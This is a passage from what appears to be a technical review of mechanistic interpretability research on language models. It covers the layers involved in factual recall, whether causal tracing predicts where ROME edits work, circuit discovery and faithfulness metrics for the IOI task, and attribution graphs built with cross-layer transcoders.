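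Their second operation, *isolate*, tests whether recall depends on every layer up to that point. The researchers choose a set of layers, give the first one the clean embedding of "Angela Merkel", and pass each chosen layer's output directly to the next chosen layer. The layers in between receive states from a run on another subject, such as Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still outputs "German", recall didn't depend on information about Merkel in the layers in between.

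The search skips as many layers as it can at each step. In one illustration, locking works from layer 9. A jump from the embedding to layer 5 fails because the model outputs "English", but a jump to layer 4 succeeds. The search then jumps from layer 4 to layer 8. The researchers call the resulting set a minimal path. To find alternatives, they repeat the search without requiring the path to end by the layer that locking identified.

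| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean path length | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Mean length of alternative paths | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Facts with a working mixture of both paths | 35.4% | 32.8% |

The path lengths include the embedding as a layer, so a typical path had about five transformer layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. Each mixture joined the early part of a fact's first path to the late part of its alternative path.

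These results are strong evidence against the idea that a single layer retrieves each fact. They are weaker evidence that the relevant layers are scattered, since two thirds of Llama's paths skipped no layers. The layers in a five-layer path also need not each hold a piece of the fact. Hochman and colleagues note that a layer may retrieve information, prepare the subject's state for retrieval, or turn what another layer retrieved into a usable form. Layer 1 of the invented model, for example, would be in every path although it stores no sport.

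In a further test of whether one state carries the fact, the researchers kept only the state at the end of the path, fed it to all later layers, and filled the earlier layers with states from the other subject. Llama then gave the wrong answer for 44.5% of facts and Qwen for 56.1%. For those facts, other tokens apparently have to read the subject's earlier states as well as the final one.

The alternative paths need more cautious interpretation. They may go unused in normal runs and, as Hochman and colleagues suggest, could be useless remnants of training. If so, an undisturbed model might still compute the fact along the first path. But their search didn't try every combination of layers, so it probably missed some paths that work.

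### Whether tracing finds the best layer to edit

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested the last inference directly. For 652 facts that GPT-J knew, they measured how much of the lost probability tracing restored at each layer. They then used ROME to edit each fact at each of nine layers and measured how much the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

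If tracing showed where to edit, edits should work better on facts with a strong trace at the edited layer. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). At most other layers it was close to zero. The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in success they could predict:

| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Strength of the trace | 1.6% |
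| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures overstate the contrast somewhat. ROME scored above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably comes from the last layer's poor results. But tracing was hardly more useful for predicting success on paraphrases. The choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variation in that success, which left most of it unexplained, and adding the trace raised the figure only to 30.3%.

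Hase and colleagues then tested four editing methods on tasks that might suit tracing better, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The trace explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation in how well the edits worked. This gain was largest when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, a task that closely imitates causal tracing. Results were similar in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers.

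These findings are consistent with the agreement Meng and colleagues saw between tracing and editing, because Meng and colleagues averaged over many facts. If the same region is the best place to edit nearly every fact, an average trace may point to it even though differences between the traces of individual facts are irrelevant to editing.

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) supports this reading. The study edited each fact at every layer of three models to find the best one. Editing every fact at the same layer worked nearly as well as using the best layer for each fact. On CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, the single layer scored 98.7%, compared with 100% when the layer was chosen separately for each fact. The largest gaps, of six to eight points, were on a dataset of biographies. Good layers largely overlapped across datasets but differed between models, so the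 best place to edit seems to depend more on the model than on the fact.

Tracing was only a rough guide to the best layer to edit. In GPT-2 XL, the layer it selected scored 68.9% on the biographies, compared with 82.6% for the best fixed layer. Datta and colleagues usually got better results by comparing the gradients for the old and new answers in each layer. But tracing did beat a random choice, and researchers still use it. *Moir* used it to select layers in six models. Park and Jo found that the best layers to edit only partly overlapped with the traced ones, so they chose layers by trying them out.

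### Why edits work in so many places

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that other layers add: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this puzzling because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones. Hochman and colleagues instead propose that if a subject has to pass through several transformations before the model can answer, an edit can succeed by changing any of them, whether or not the fact is stored there.

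*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how an edit can succeed in a layer that plays no part in recall. Suppose an MLP layer has two neurons, with activations (−1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (1, 0) for the Colosseum. The layer's output weights ignore the first neuron and add "Rome" in proportion to the second, which is inactive in both cases. Patching both activations from the Colosseum into the Eiffel Tower's run doesn't change the layer's output. But if we patch only along the diagonal direction (1, 1), the activations become (0, 1), and the layer adds "Rome". The patch has used a difference in the neuron that the output weights ignore to activate the one that was inactive.

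The researchers found directions like this in GPT-2 XL. Patching along them changed the model's answers, but patching the whole layer had a negligible effect, as did patching along only the part of each direction that passes through the output weights. They also showed that ROME edits in many middle layers are roughly equivalent to an intervention on one such direction. An edit can therefore work by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use, although this doesn't prove that any particular edit does.

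Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that a successful edit can be misleading evidence of location. They studied truthfulness in a 7-billion-parameter model, not a single fact. Earlier researchers had used probes to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads, and a simple edit to those heads made its answers more truthful. The same kind of edit did much less at random heads, which seemed to confirm the location. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads often did as well as the selected ones. They then tried 24 heads one at a time and found five where editing that head alone was as effective as training across all the layers.

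Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit is little or no evidence of location. A single fact might be more localised than truthfulness, but a claim about its location should meet the same standard. An edit has to succeed at the proposed location and fail elsewhere, and ROME succeeds almost everywhere.

### Changing an answer or removing a fact

Most of these tests count an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer, which is a low standard if the goal is to remove the old fact. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that location matters more under a stricter test. They trained three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, updating only selected components each time. One selection came from causal tracing. Another, with the same number of trainable parameters, consisted of the MLP layers where probes showed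 the athlete's sport becoming readable.

The edits to these lookup layers carried over better to multiple-choice questions, where the edited models gave the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than models with edits placed by other methods. The researchers then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered about 20% of the forgotten facts after edits to the lookup layers, but up to 63% after edits placed by causal tracing. After the causal tracing edits, probes could still predict the true sport from early layers almost perfectly, so these edits had mostly changed how the model used the fact.

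According to Guo and colleagues, the difference arises because methods that measure only effects on the output tend to favour components that extract the answer, which a new question format can bypass. The advantage was not universal. For example, most selections performed about equally well when the researchers changed every basketball player's sport to golf. But for individual athletes, editing the layers where the sport became readable changed the fact more durably than editing the components with the largest effect on the answer.

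## Circuits: the parts that carry out one task

Most experiments on factual recall change one component at a time, or a few neighbouring layers. To explain a whole behaviour, researchers also need to know which components work together. They treat the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads, the MLP layers, the input embeddings and the output. An edge connects a node to a later node that takes its output as input. A circuit is a selection of these nodes and edges that is thought to carry out one task. Researchers run a circuit alone by ablating everything outside it.

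### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, which examined how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification (IOI). One way to solve it is to list the names, drop any name that occurs twice and output the one left.

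On 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average lead of 3.56. This is a lenient criterion. The right name had an average probability of only 49%. In the set-up used in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), the model answered 79.7% of prompts correctly.

The researchers used path patching to trace the answer backwards, from heads that affect the logits directly to heads that affect those heads, and so on. Their replacement values came from prompts with three unrelated names. The circuit therefore covers how the model chooses between names, but not how it recognises that a name should come next. It has 26 heads in seven classes:

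| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and signal the repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At "to", read this signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
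| Name movers | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | At "to", attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

The evidence for the name movers is strong. They attend mostly to the right name, and they copy names in general. When the researchers multiplied the states of various names by these heads' OV matrices, the same name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

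The S-inhibition heads write two signals, one for the repeated name itself and one for where it first occurred. The researchers patched in outputs from altered prompts to separate the two, and found that

lead of the right name ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t.

Here p is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name. The token signal t takes the same values, or 0 if it points to an unrelated name. Reversing both signals should give a lead of −3.30, and the measured lead was −3.16. The model therefore relies mainly on a position in the sentence to rule out "John", which we would not expect from the three-step procedure.

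When the researchers ablated all three name movers, the lead unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because other heads took over (an early example of self-repair). The researchers selected eight of these backup heads using an arbitrary threshold. Before the ablation, four of them had behaved much like name movers, but one had mostly attended to the first "John" and copied it.

The researchers also used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. If the model detects the wrong name by its repetition, repeating the right name should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while adding one about John lowered it to 0.4%. The researchers acknowledged that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

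The 26 heads can't do the task alone. The researchers left all the MLP layers in place, and the model failed when they ablated every MLP layer after the first.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F(C) be the average lead of the right name when only circuit C is running, and F(M) the lead for the full model. C∖K is the circuit without a set of heads K. *Interpretability in the Wild* proposed three tests:

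- Faithfulness: the gap |F(M) − F(C)| should be small.
- Completeness: for every set K of heads in the circuit, |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| should be small. The circuit and the model should respond alike to damage.
- Minimality: for every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K such that removing v as well as K makes a large difference.

Suppose either of two heads, A and B, is enough to produce the right answer. A circuit with only A is faithful. But it is incomplete, because if we remove A from both the circuit and the model, the model still produces the right answer through B and the circuit doesn't. A circuit with both heads is complete, and it is also minimal, because once A is gone, the right answer depends on B.

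The IOI circuit had a gap of 0.46, so it kept 87% of the model's lead. It also passed the minimality test, although some heads changed the lead by only about 1%. The results for completeness were mixed. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads affected the circuit and the model similarly. But when the researchers searched for the worst set, they found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original lead. They could not check every set, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

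A simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads had a gap of only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the full circuit and would have been preferred on that measure alone, even though it left out more of the mechanism. Removing random sets of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

### Automated discovery

Finding the IOI circuit took a lot of manual work. Automated methods start from a task, a set of prompts and a graph, and search for the edges to keep. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes edges one at a time:

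1. Start with every edge in the circuit, and save the model's states on clean and corrupted prompts.
2. Begin at the output and work backwards through the nodes.
3. For each edge into a node, replace what it carries with the corrupted value. Measure how much further this moves the output from the full model's.
4. If the increase is below a threshold, leave the edge ablated permanently. Otherwise restore it.

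The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, the sum of p·ln(p/q) over all tokens, where p is the full model's probability for a token and q is the circuit's. If the model gives two tokens 90% and 10% and the circuit gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is about 0.04.

The circuit ACDC finds can depend on the order of its tests. If either of two parts is enough for the task, ACDC removes the one it tests first and then has to keep the other. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) shuffled the order of the heads within each layer of GPT-2 small and ran ACDC on the IOI task with a fixed threshold. The circuits had 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them.

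Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to every edge at once. An edge's score is the change in the sending node's output times the slope of the metric with respect to the receiving node's input. Scoring the whole graph takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and the researcher keeps the edges with the largest scores. The integrated-gradients form, EAP-IG, usually averages the slope at five points. In the earlier example, a head's attention weight falls by 0.88. The estimate from a single slope was only 0.02, but averaging the slopes at the midpoints of five equal steps gives 0.89.

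Both forms of EAP score each edge separately, so they can misjudge edges that matter only in combination. Other methods use gradient descent to select all the edges together, aiming to preserve the output with as few edges as possible. Khadka applied the pruning agent, trained on twelve tasks, to seven new ones without further training. On the six new tasks with published circuits, it recovered 42 of the 44 components that earlier studies had named.

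### Circuits for facts

In the IOI task, the answer is already in the prompt. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked instead for circuits that recall facts from the weights. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, they used ACDC, mainly on GPT-2 medium, with prompts such as "The official language of France is". They set each edge's contribution to zero, measured the fall in the log-probability of the right answer, and removed the edge if the fall was below a threshold.

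They built one circuit per relation, from facts that the model already recalled correctly. They then ran each circuit alone and counted how often the right answer was among its top ten tokens, on those facts and on a separate test set.

| Relation | Edges | Circuit, known facts | Full model, test facts | Circuit, test facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's capital | 451 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Country's language | 329 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
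| Person's native language | 92 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Landmark's country | 278 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Colour inside a fruit | 433 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Average of 14 relations | – | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The circuits contained less than a tenth of the graph and kept over 70% of the model's performance on average, but they failed almost completely on fruit. Random circuits of the same size scored zero on every relation, though this is a weak comparison because a random tenth of a model may not be able to produce any sensible word.

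Surprisingly, some circuits outperformed the full model on the test facts. Yao and colleagues suggest that the other components had been adding noise. But a top-ten score can't distinguish a circuit that retrieves the fact from one that simply raises the logits of many languages, as the relation heads that Chughtai and colleagues found do. The second kind of circuit would also improve the score, because the right language would often be among the top ten.

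Yao and colleagues also examined edited models. After a ROME edit, the new information appeared mainly at the edited layer, and attention heads then carried it to the last token. Fine-tuning instead added the new answer directly, which then dominated the later computation.

### What a faithfulness score depends on

The IOI circuit's score of 87% depends partly on how the researchers tested it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit in several ways. Ablating edges instead of whole nodes raised the score considerably. Using values from single prompts instead of averages lowered it, as did ablating all token positions alike. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which ablated edges at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly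 than the whole model did.

The score also depends on whether researchers average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's lead is 1 on one prompt and 9 on another, and the circuit's leads are 3 and 6. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 4.5/5, or 90%. Averaging the percentages for each prompt, 300% and 67%, gives 183%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit.

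An average can hide failures, as in this example, where 90% describes neither prompt. On the IOI task, the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spread over as much as 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the model's own lead is close to zero.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that computes what proportion of the characters so far are the letter "x". One edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The edge counts as part of the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but not when its value is replaced with the value from another input, which changes nothing. Three discovery algorithms had seemed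 to fail on this model because earlier researchers searched for the circuit using values from other inputs but judged the result against the circuit defined by zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for both steps, all three algorithms found the circuit perfectly.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) found the same problem in Qwen3-0.6B. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's lead on questions about capitals by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The activations were nearly constant across questions, so these neurons seem to supply a general signal that the model depends on rather than information about a particular capital.

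Results also differ over how well one circuit covers all the prompts for a task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, built a separate circuit for each prompt in six tasks and seven models, and found that prompts for the same task shared many components. But *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared variants of the same task and found that their circuits shared only 30% to 66% of their highest-ranked edges on average. In one variant of a task where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to track which things belong together, the variant's own circuit had a faithfulness of 93%, while a circuit from another variant reached only 39%.

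### Current standings on the benchmark

To compare discovery methods under fixed conditions, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, set common prompts, replacement values and metrics for four tasks. They define faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(everything ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(everything ablated)),

where m is a difference between two logits. Each method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. The main score is the area between the curve of f and the line f = 1, so zero is best. A separate score counts only how well the circuits perform the task, since a circuit that leaves out components working against the answer may do better than the full model.

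| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen2.5 0.5B | IOI, Llama 3.1 8B | Hard science questions, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG did best overall. Exact patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, perhaps because it needs so much compute that Mueller and colleagues had to use fewer examples. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reported especially good results in a later competition from combining several methods and from discarding components with unstable effects.

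The near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the area is measured on a linear scale, so circuits with more than a fifth of the edges account for 80% of it. A method could fail completely on all circuits with less than 1% of the edges, become perfect at 2%, and still score below 0.02, where 0 is perfect. Yet those small circuits are the ones people have a chance of understanding. Identifying the mechanism also seems harder than reproducing the output. When Mueller and colleagues tested the methods on a model they had trained to use a known IOI circuit, the standard form of EAP-IG scored 0.71 at telling the circuit's edges from the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

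### Many circuits for the same behaviour

A network may contain several equally faithful circuits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched for them in networks small enough that every possible circuit could be checked. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Many of its circuits reproduced the function perfectly.

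Méloux and colleagues also found that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. For example, one can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which involve different intermediate steps. When they instead started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network, more than one algorithm passed the causal tests perfectly, and a single algorithm could fit in several places.

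Chen and colleagues found a similar result in GPT-2 small. They searched for IOI circuits that work even when everything outside them outputs zero, and penalised each new circuit for reusing edges from earlier ones. Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, chose the right name every time but shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges in either. Only 11 edges appeared in every one of 20 such circuits. Without the penalty, the number rose only to 20.

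Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active in normal operation, unlike backup heads. Their experiments don't fully establish this. A search through about 32,000 edges may find a combination that works only because all the other edges are turned off. The criterion was also weak, since a circuit only had to give one name a higher probability than the other. When Chen and colleagues used a different method and required the circuits to match the model's probabilities for all tokens, the least similar pair shared 34% of its edges, compared with 6% when the circuits only had to do the task.

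Their smallest circuit, which has only three edges, illustrates the danger. The edges run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of one head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. The circuit chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Because the head's queries and keys receive no input, it must attend equally to every position. The head also appears to be one of the negative name movers from *Interpretability in the Wild*, which lower the logits of names they attend to. If so, it would lower the logit of "John", which occurs twice, more than that of "Mary", and the isolated circuit would solve the task by counting names. In the full model, the same head attends selectively.

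In a second experiment, Yavuz looked for alternatives among individual neurons. The models answered "Scar" to a two-step question about the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz then set 12 neurons to the values they had for the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", which made the models prefer "Simba". Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 and found that changing four neurons was enough to produce this preference in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B.

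For similar questions, two non-overlapping subsets of neurons could each change the answer in 3 of 10 cases in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident. Values from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the original answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption.

### Small models, large models and other architectures

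Researchers study GPT-2 small partly in the hope that its circuits recur in larger models. But it isn't obvious when two models count as having the same circuit, a question Trott raises in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*. Head numbers are arbitrary, so a comparison has to use the heads' roles or the circuit's structure.

Even models trained in the same way can differ. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) looked for the smallest sets of heads that met a strict threshold on the IOI task. In five models with GPT-2 small's architecture, trained identically except for the random seed, the smallest sets had two or three heads. For GPT-2 small itself, the smallest set found had four.

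Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families by removing the most important heads one by one until performance fell by 80%. The table shows how many removals this took.

| Task | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Continuing repeated random tokens | 22 | 28 | 6 | 6 |
| Facts known to every model in the family | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 |

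Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their keys and values. Qwen2.5 uses it and Pythia does not. But Venkatesh acknowledges that the two model families also differ in their training data and tokenizers. In addition, disabling a shared unit in Qwen2.5 7B affects seven heads at once.

A single removal also probably doesn't expose a circuit for facts. In both Qwen models in the table, the critical head was in the first layer for both facts and the IOI task. Damage there could disrupt how the model processes almost any text. The choice of facts also matters. Pythia 6.9B needed only 4 removals instead of 93 when Venkatesh included harder facts that the smaller models didn't know.

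*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared models of about a billion parameters and found that the details of their circuits differed. If this also holds for the largest models, researchers will have to repeat the search for each one. Some evidence suggests that circuits transfer partially within a model family. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) used the importance of components in a small model to predict a circuit in a larger one. The predictions were often faithful, especially from the 1-billion- to the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but worse for larger gaps in size and for Qwen2.5.

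### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets the chosen criteria, so whether an explanation is identifiable depends on the criteria as well as the model. If either part A or part B is enough to carry out a task, the smallest faithful circuit could be A alone or B alone. If we also require completeness, only the circuit containing both qualifies.

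For a real model, we would have to fix the prompts, the ablation method and the level of detail, and then test the circuit's response to every combination of removals. That would show which parts belong to the circuit, but to show what they compute, we would also need to rule out other interpretations of their internal states.

An explanation doesn't always need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues note that one could accept any explanation that gives correct predictions or allows reliable control. Philosophers of science also accept several explanations of one phenomenon when the explanations answer different questions or simplify the phenomenon in different ways. The explanations of the XOR network conflict more directly, because they answer the same question at the same level of detail.

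How much uniqueness matters depends on the purpose. Removing a behaviour requires finding every mechanism that can produce it, because any mechanism left in place may still do so. Showing that a model uses a particular mechanism requires ruling out the alternatives, though not necessarily every conceivable one. An intervention can decide between two explanations if they predict different results. If GPT-2 small solved the IOI task only by counting names, as the three-edge circuit seems to, changing the position signal from the S-inhibition heads should make no difference. In the full model, reversing that signal alone changed the correct name's lead from 3.55 to −0.99.

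## Attribution graphs: tracing features through a large model

A circuit of attention heads and MLP layers shows which parts of a model a task depends on, but an edge between two parts carries everything one writes and the other reads. Ameisen and colleagues consider heads and layers too coarse because each does many unrelated jobs. For instance, the head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that links the two tokens of a year also helps measure the width of a line. Neurons are smaller, but many are polysemantic.

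Ameisen and colleagues therefore trace how the features of a trained dictionary affect one another. They draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are mostly features active on that prompt, and its edges show how much each feature contributes to others and to the answer. They introduced the method in March 2025 with an 18-layer research model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

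### The cross-layer transcoder

The features of a sparse autoencoder describe the model's state at one point in the network. To trace how a feature before an MLP layer affects one after it, we still have to go through the layer's neurons, and a neuron's response to one feature depends on which other features are active. A transcoder approximates the whole layer. Its features work like neurons, with encoder vectors as input weights and decoder vectors as output weights, but only a small fraction of them are active at once.

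In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads from one layer but helps to reconstruct the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and y(ℓ) is the MLP layer's real output, the CLT computes

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ)x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1, ℓ)a(1) + D(2, ℓ)a(2) + … + D(ℓ, ℓ)a(ℓ)

Here a(ℓ) lists the activations of the features that read from layer ℓ, and ŷ(ℓ) is the reconstructed output. E(ℓ) contains the encoder vectors, and D(k, ℓ) contains the decoder vectors through which features from layer k write to layer ℓ. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training minimises

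loss = sum over layers of |ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)|² + λ × sum over features of tanh(c·|dᵢ|·aᵢ),

where dᵢ joins all of feature i's decoder vectors into one long vector, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the second penalises active features. Because tanh levels off at 1, raising its input from 0 to 1 adds 0.76 to the sum, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 0.004. Training therefore mainly limits how many features are active, not how strongly.

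CLT features can write to later layers, which makes the graphs shorter. In many models, the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying earlier information to stop newer outputs from obscuring it. A per-layer transcoder, whose features write only to their own layer's output, may need a new feature for each round of amplification. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT combined them into features in layer 1.

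The drawback is that a CLT's many decoder vectors take a lot of compute to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. For the 9-billion-parameter version, a CLT with 5 million features would take about 3,800 hours.

### The replacement model and its local version

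A replacement model uses the CLT's reconstructions in place of all the MLP outputs and leaves attention unchanged. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. To exclude trivial predictions, Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original model continued correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text.

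This CLT averaged 88 active features per token and had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%. These errors can compound in the replacement model, because an error in one layer distorts the input to the next.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model:

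1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its states.
2. At every layer and position, they add an error term, the difference between the real MLP output and its reconstruction.
3. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their recorded values.

The result reproduces the original model's output exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for that input, because the error terms are specific to it. The match is also no evidence that the features are right. Even if the transcoder's features never became active, the error terms would supply the whole MLP output and the match would still be exact.

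### Edges and a three-node example

The graph has four kinds of node: token embeddings, active features, error terms and output logits. With attention and normalisation frozen, the only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's threshold, so a feature's input before the threshold is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes. Each contribution is an edge. For a source feature s and a target t,

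edge weight = aₛ × w(s→t),

where aₛ is the source's activation. The effective weight w(s→t) is the amount that one unit of the source adds to the target's input. It covers every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads, but not routes through other features, which have edges of their own.

Suppose a feature for Michael Jordan is active at "Jordan" with strength 2. A head at "of" puts 0.75 of its attention on "Jordan". After passing through the head's OV circuit, the feature's decoder vectors have a dot product of 2 with the encoder vector of a basketball feature at "of". The effective weight from the Jordan feature to the basketball feature is therefore 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. The third node is the logit of "basketball", which the Jordan feature also affects directly through another head.

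| Edge | Source activation | Effective weight | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan feature → basketball feature | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Basketball feature → logit | 3 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Jordan feature → logit | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

If the basketball feature has a threshold of 1, its input of 3 passes unchanged, and the two features together add 3.0 to the logit. Halving the Jordan feature halves this to 1.5. But reducing it from 2 to 0.5 gives the basketball feature an input of 0.75, which is below the threshold. The logit then receives only 0.15, whereas scaling the edges in proportion would give 0.75.

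### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the sum for all edges into the same node. The logit in the example gets 0.8 of its input from the basketball feature and 0.2 from the Jordan feature. The basketball feature gets all of its input from the Jordan feature, whose total influence on the logit is therefore 0.2 + 1 × 0.8 = 1. In matrix form, if A holds these shares, the influence along paths of every length is

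B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The influence calculation uses absolute values, so a feature that suppresses the answer counts as much as one that promotes it. However, a feature also counts as important when its effects along two routes cancel out.

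The same calculation shows how much of a graph depends on error nodes. If an error node supplied a quarter of the basketball feature's input, its influence on the logit would be 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. The replacement score is the share of influence that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. Here it would be 0.8 if tokens fully explained the Jordan feature. The completeness score is more lenient, and measures how much of the input to important nodes does not come from error nodes.

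In two example graphs for the same prompt, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for per-layer transcoders. Their completeness scores were close, at 0.80 and 0.78. Path length may explain much of the difference in replacement scores, because losses compound along a path. If 80% of each node's input comes from other features or tokens, a two-step path keeps 64% of the influence and a four-step path keeps 41%. On a different prompt, about capitals, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

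More pruning makes a graph easier to read but less complete, as Ameisen and colleagues show for a prompt that asks for an acronym:

| Influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

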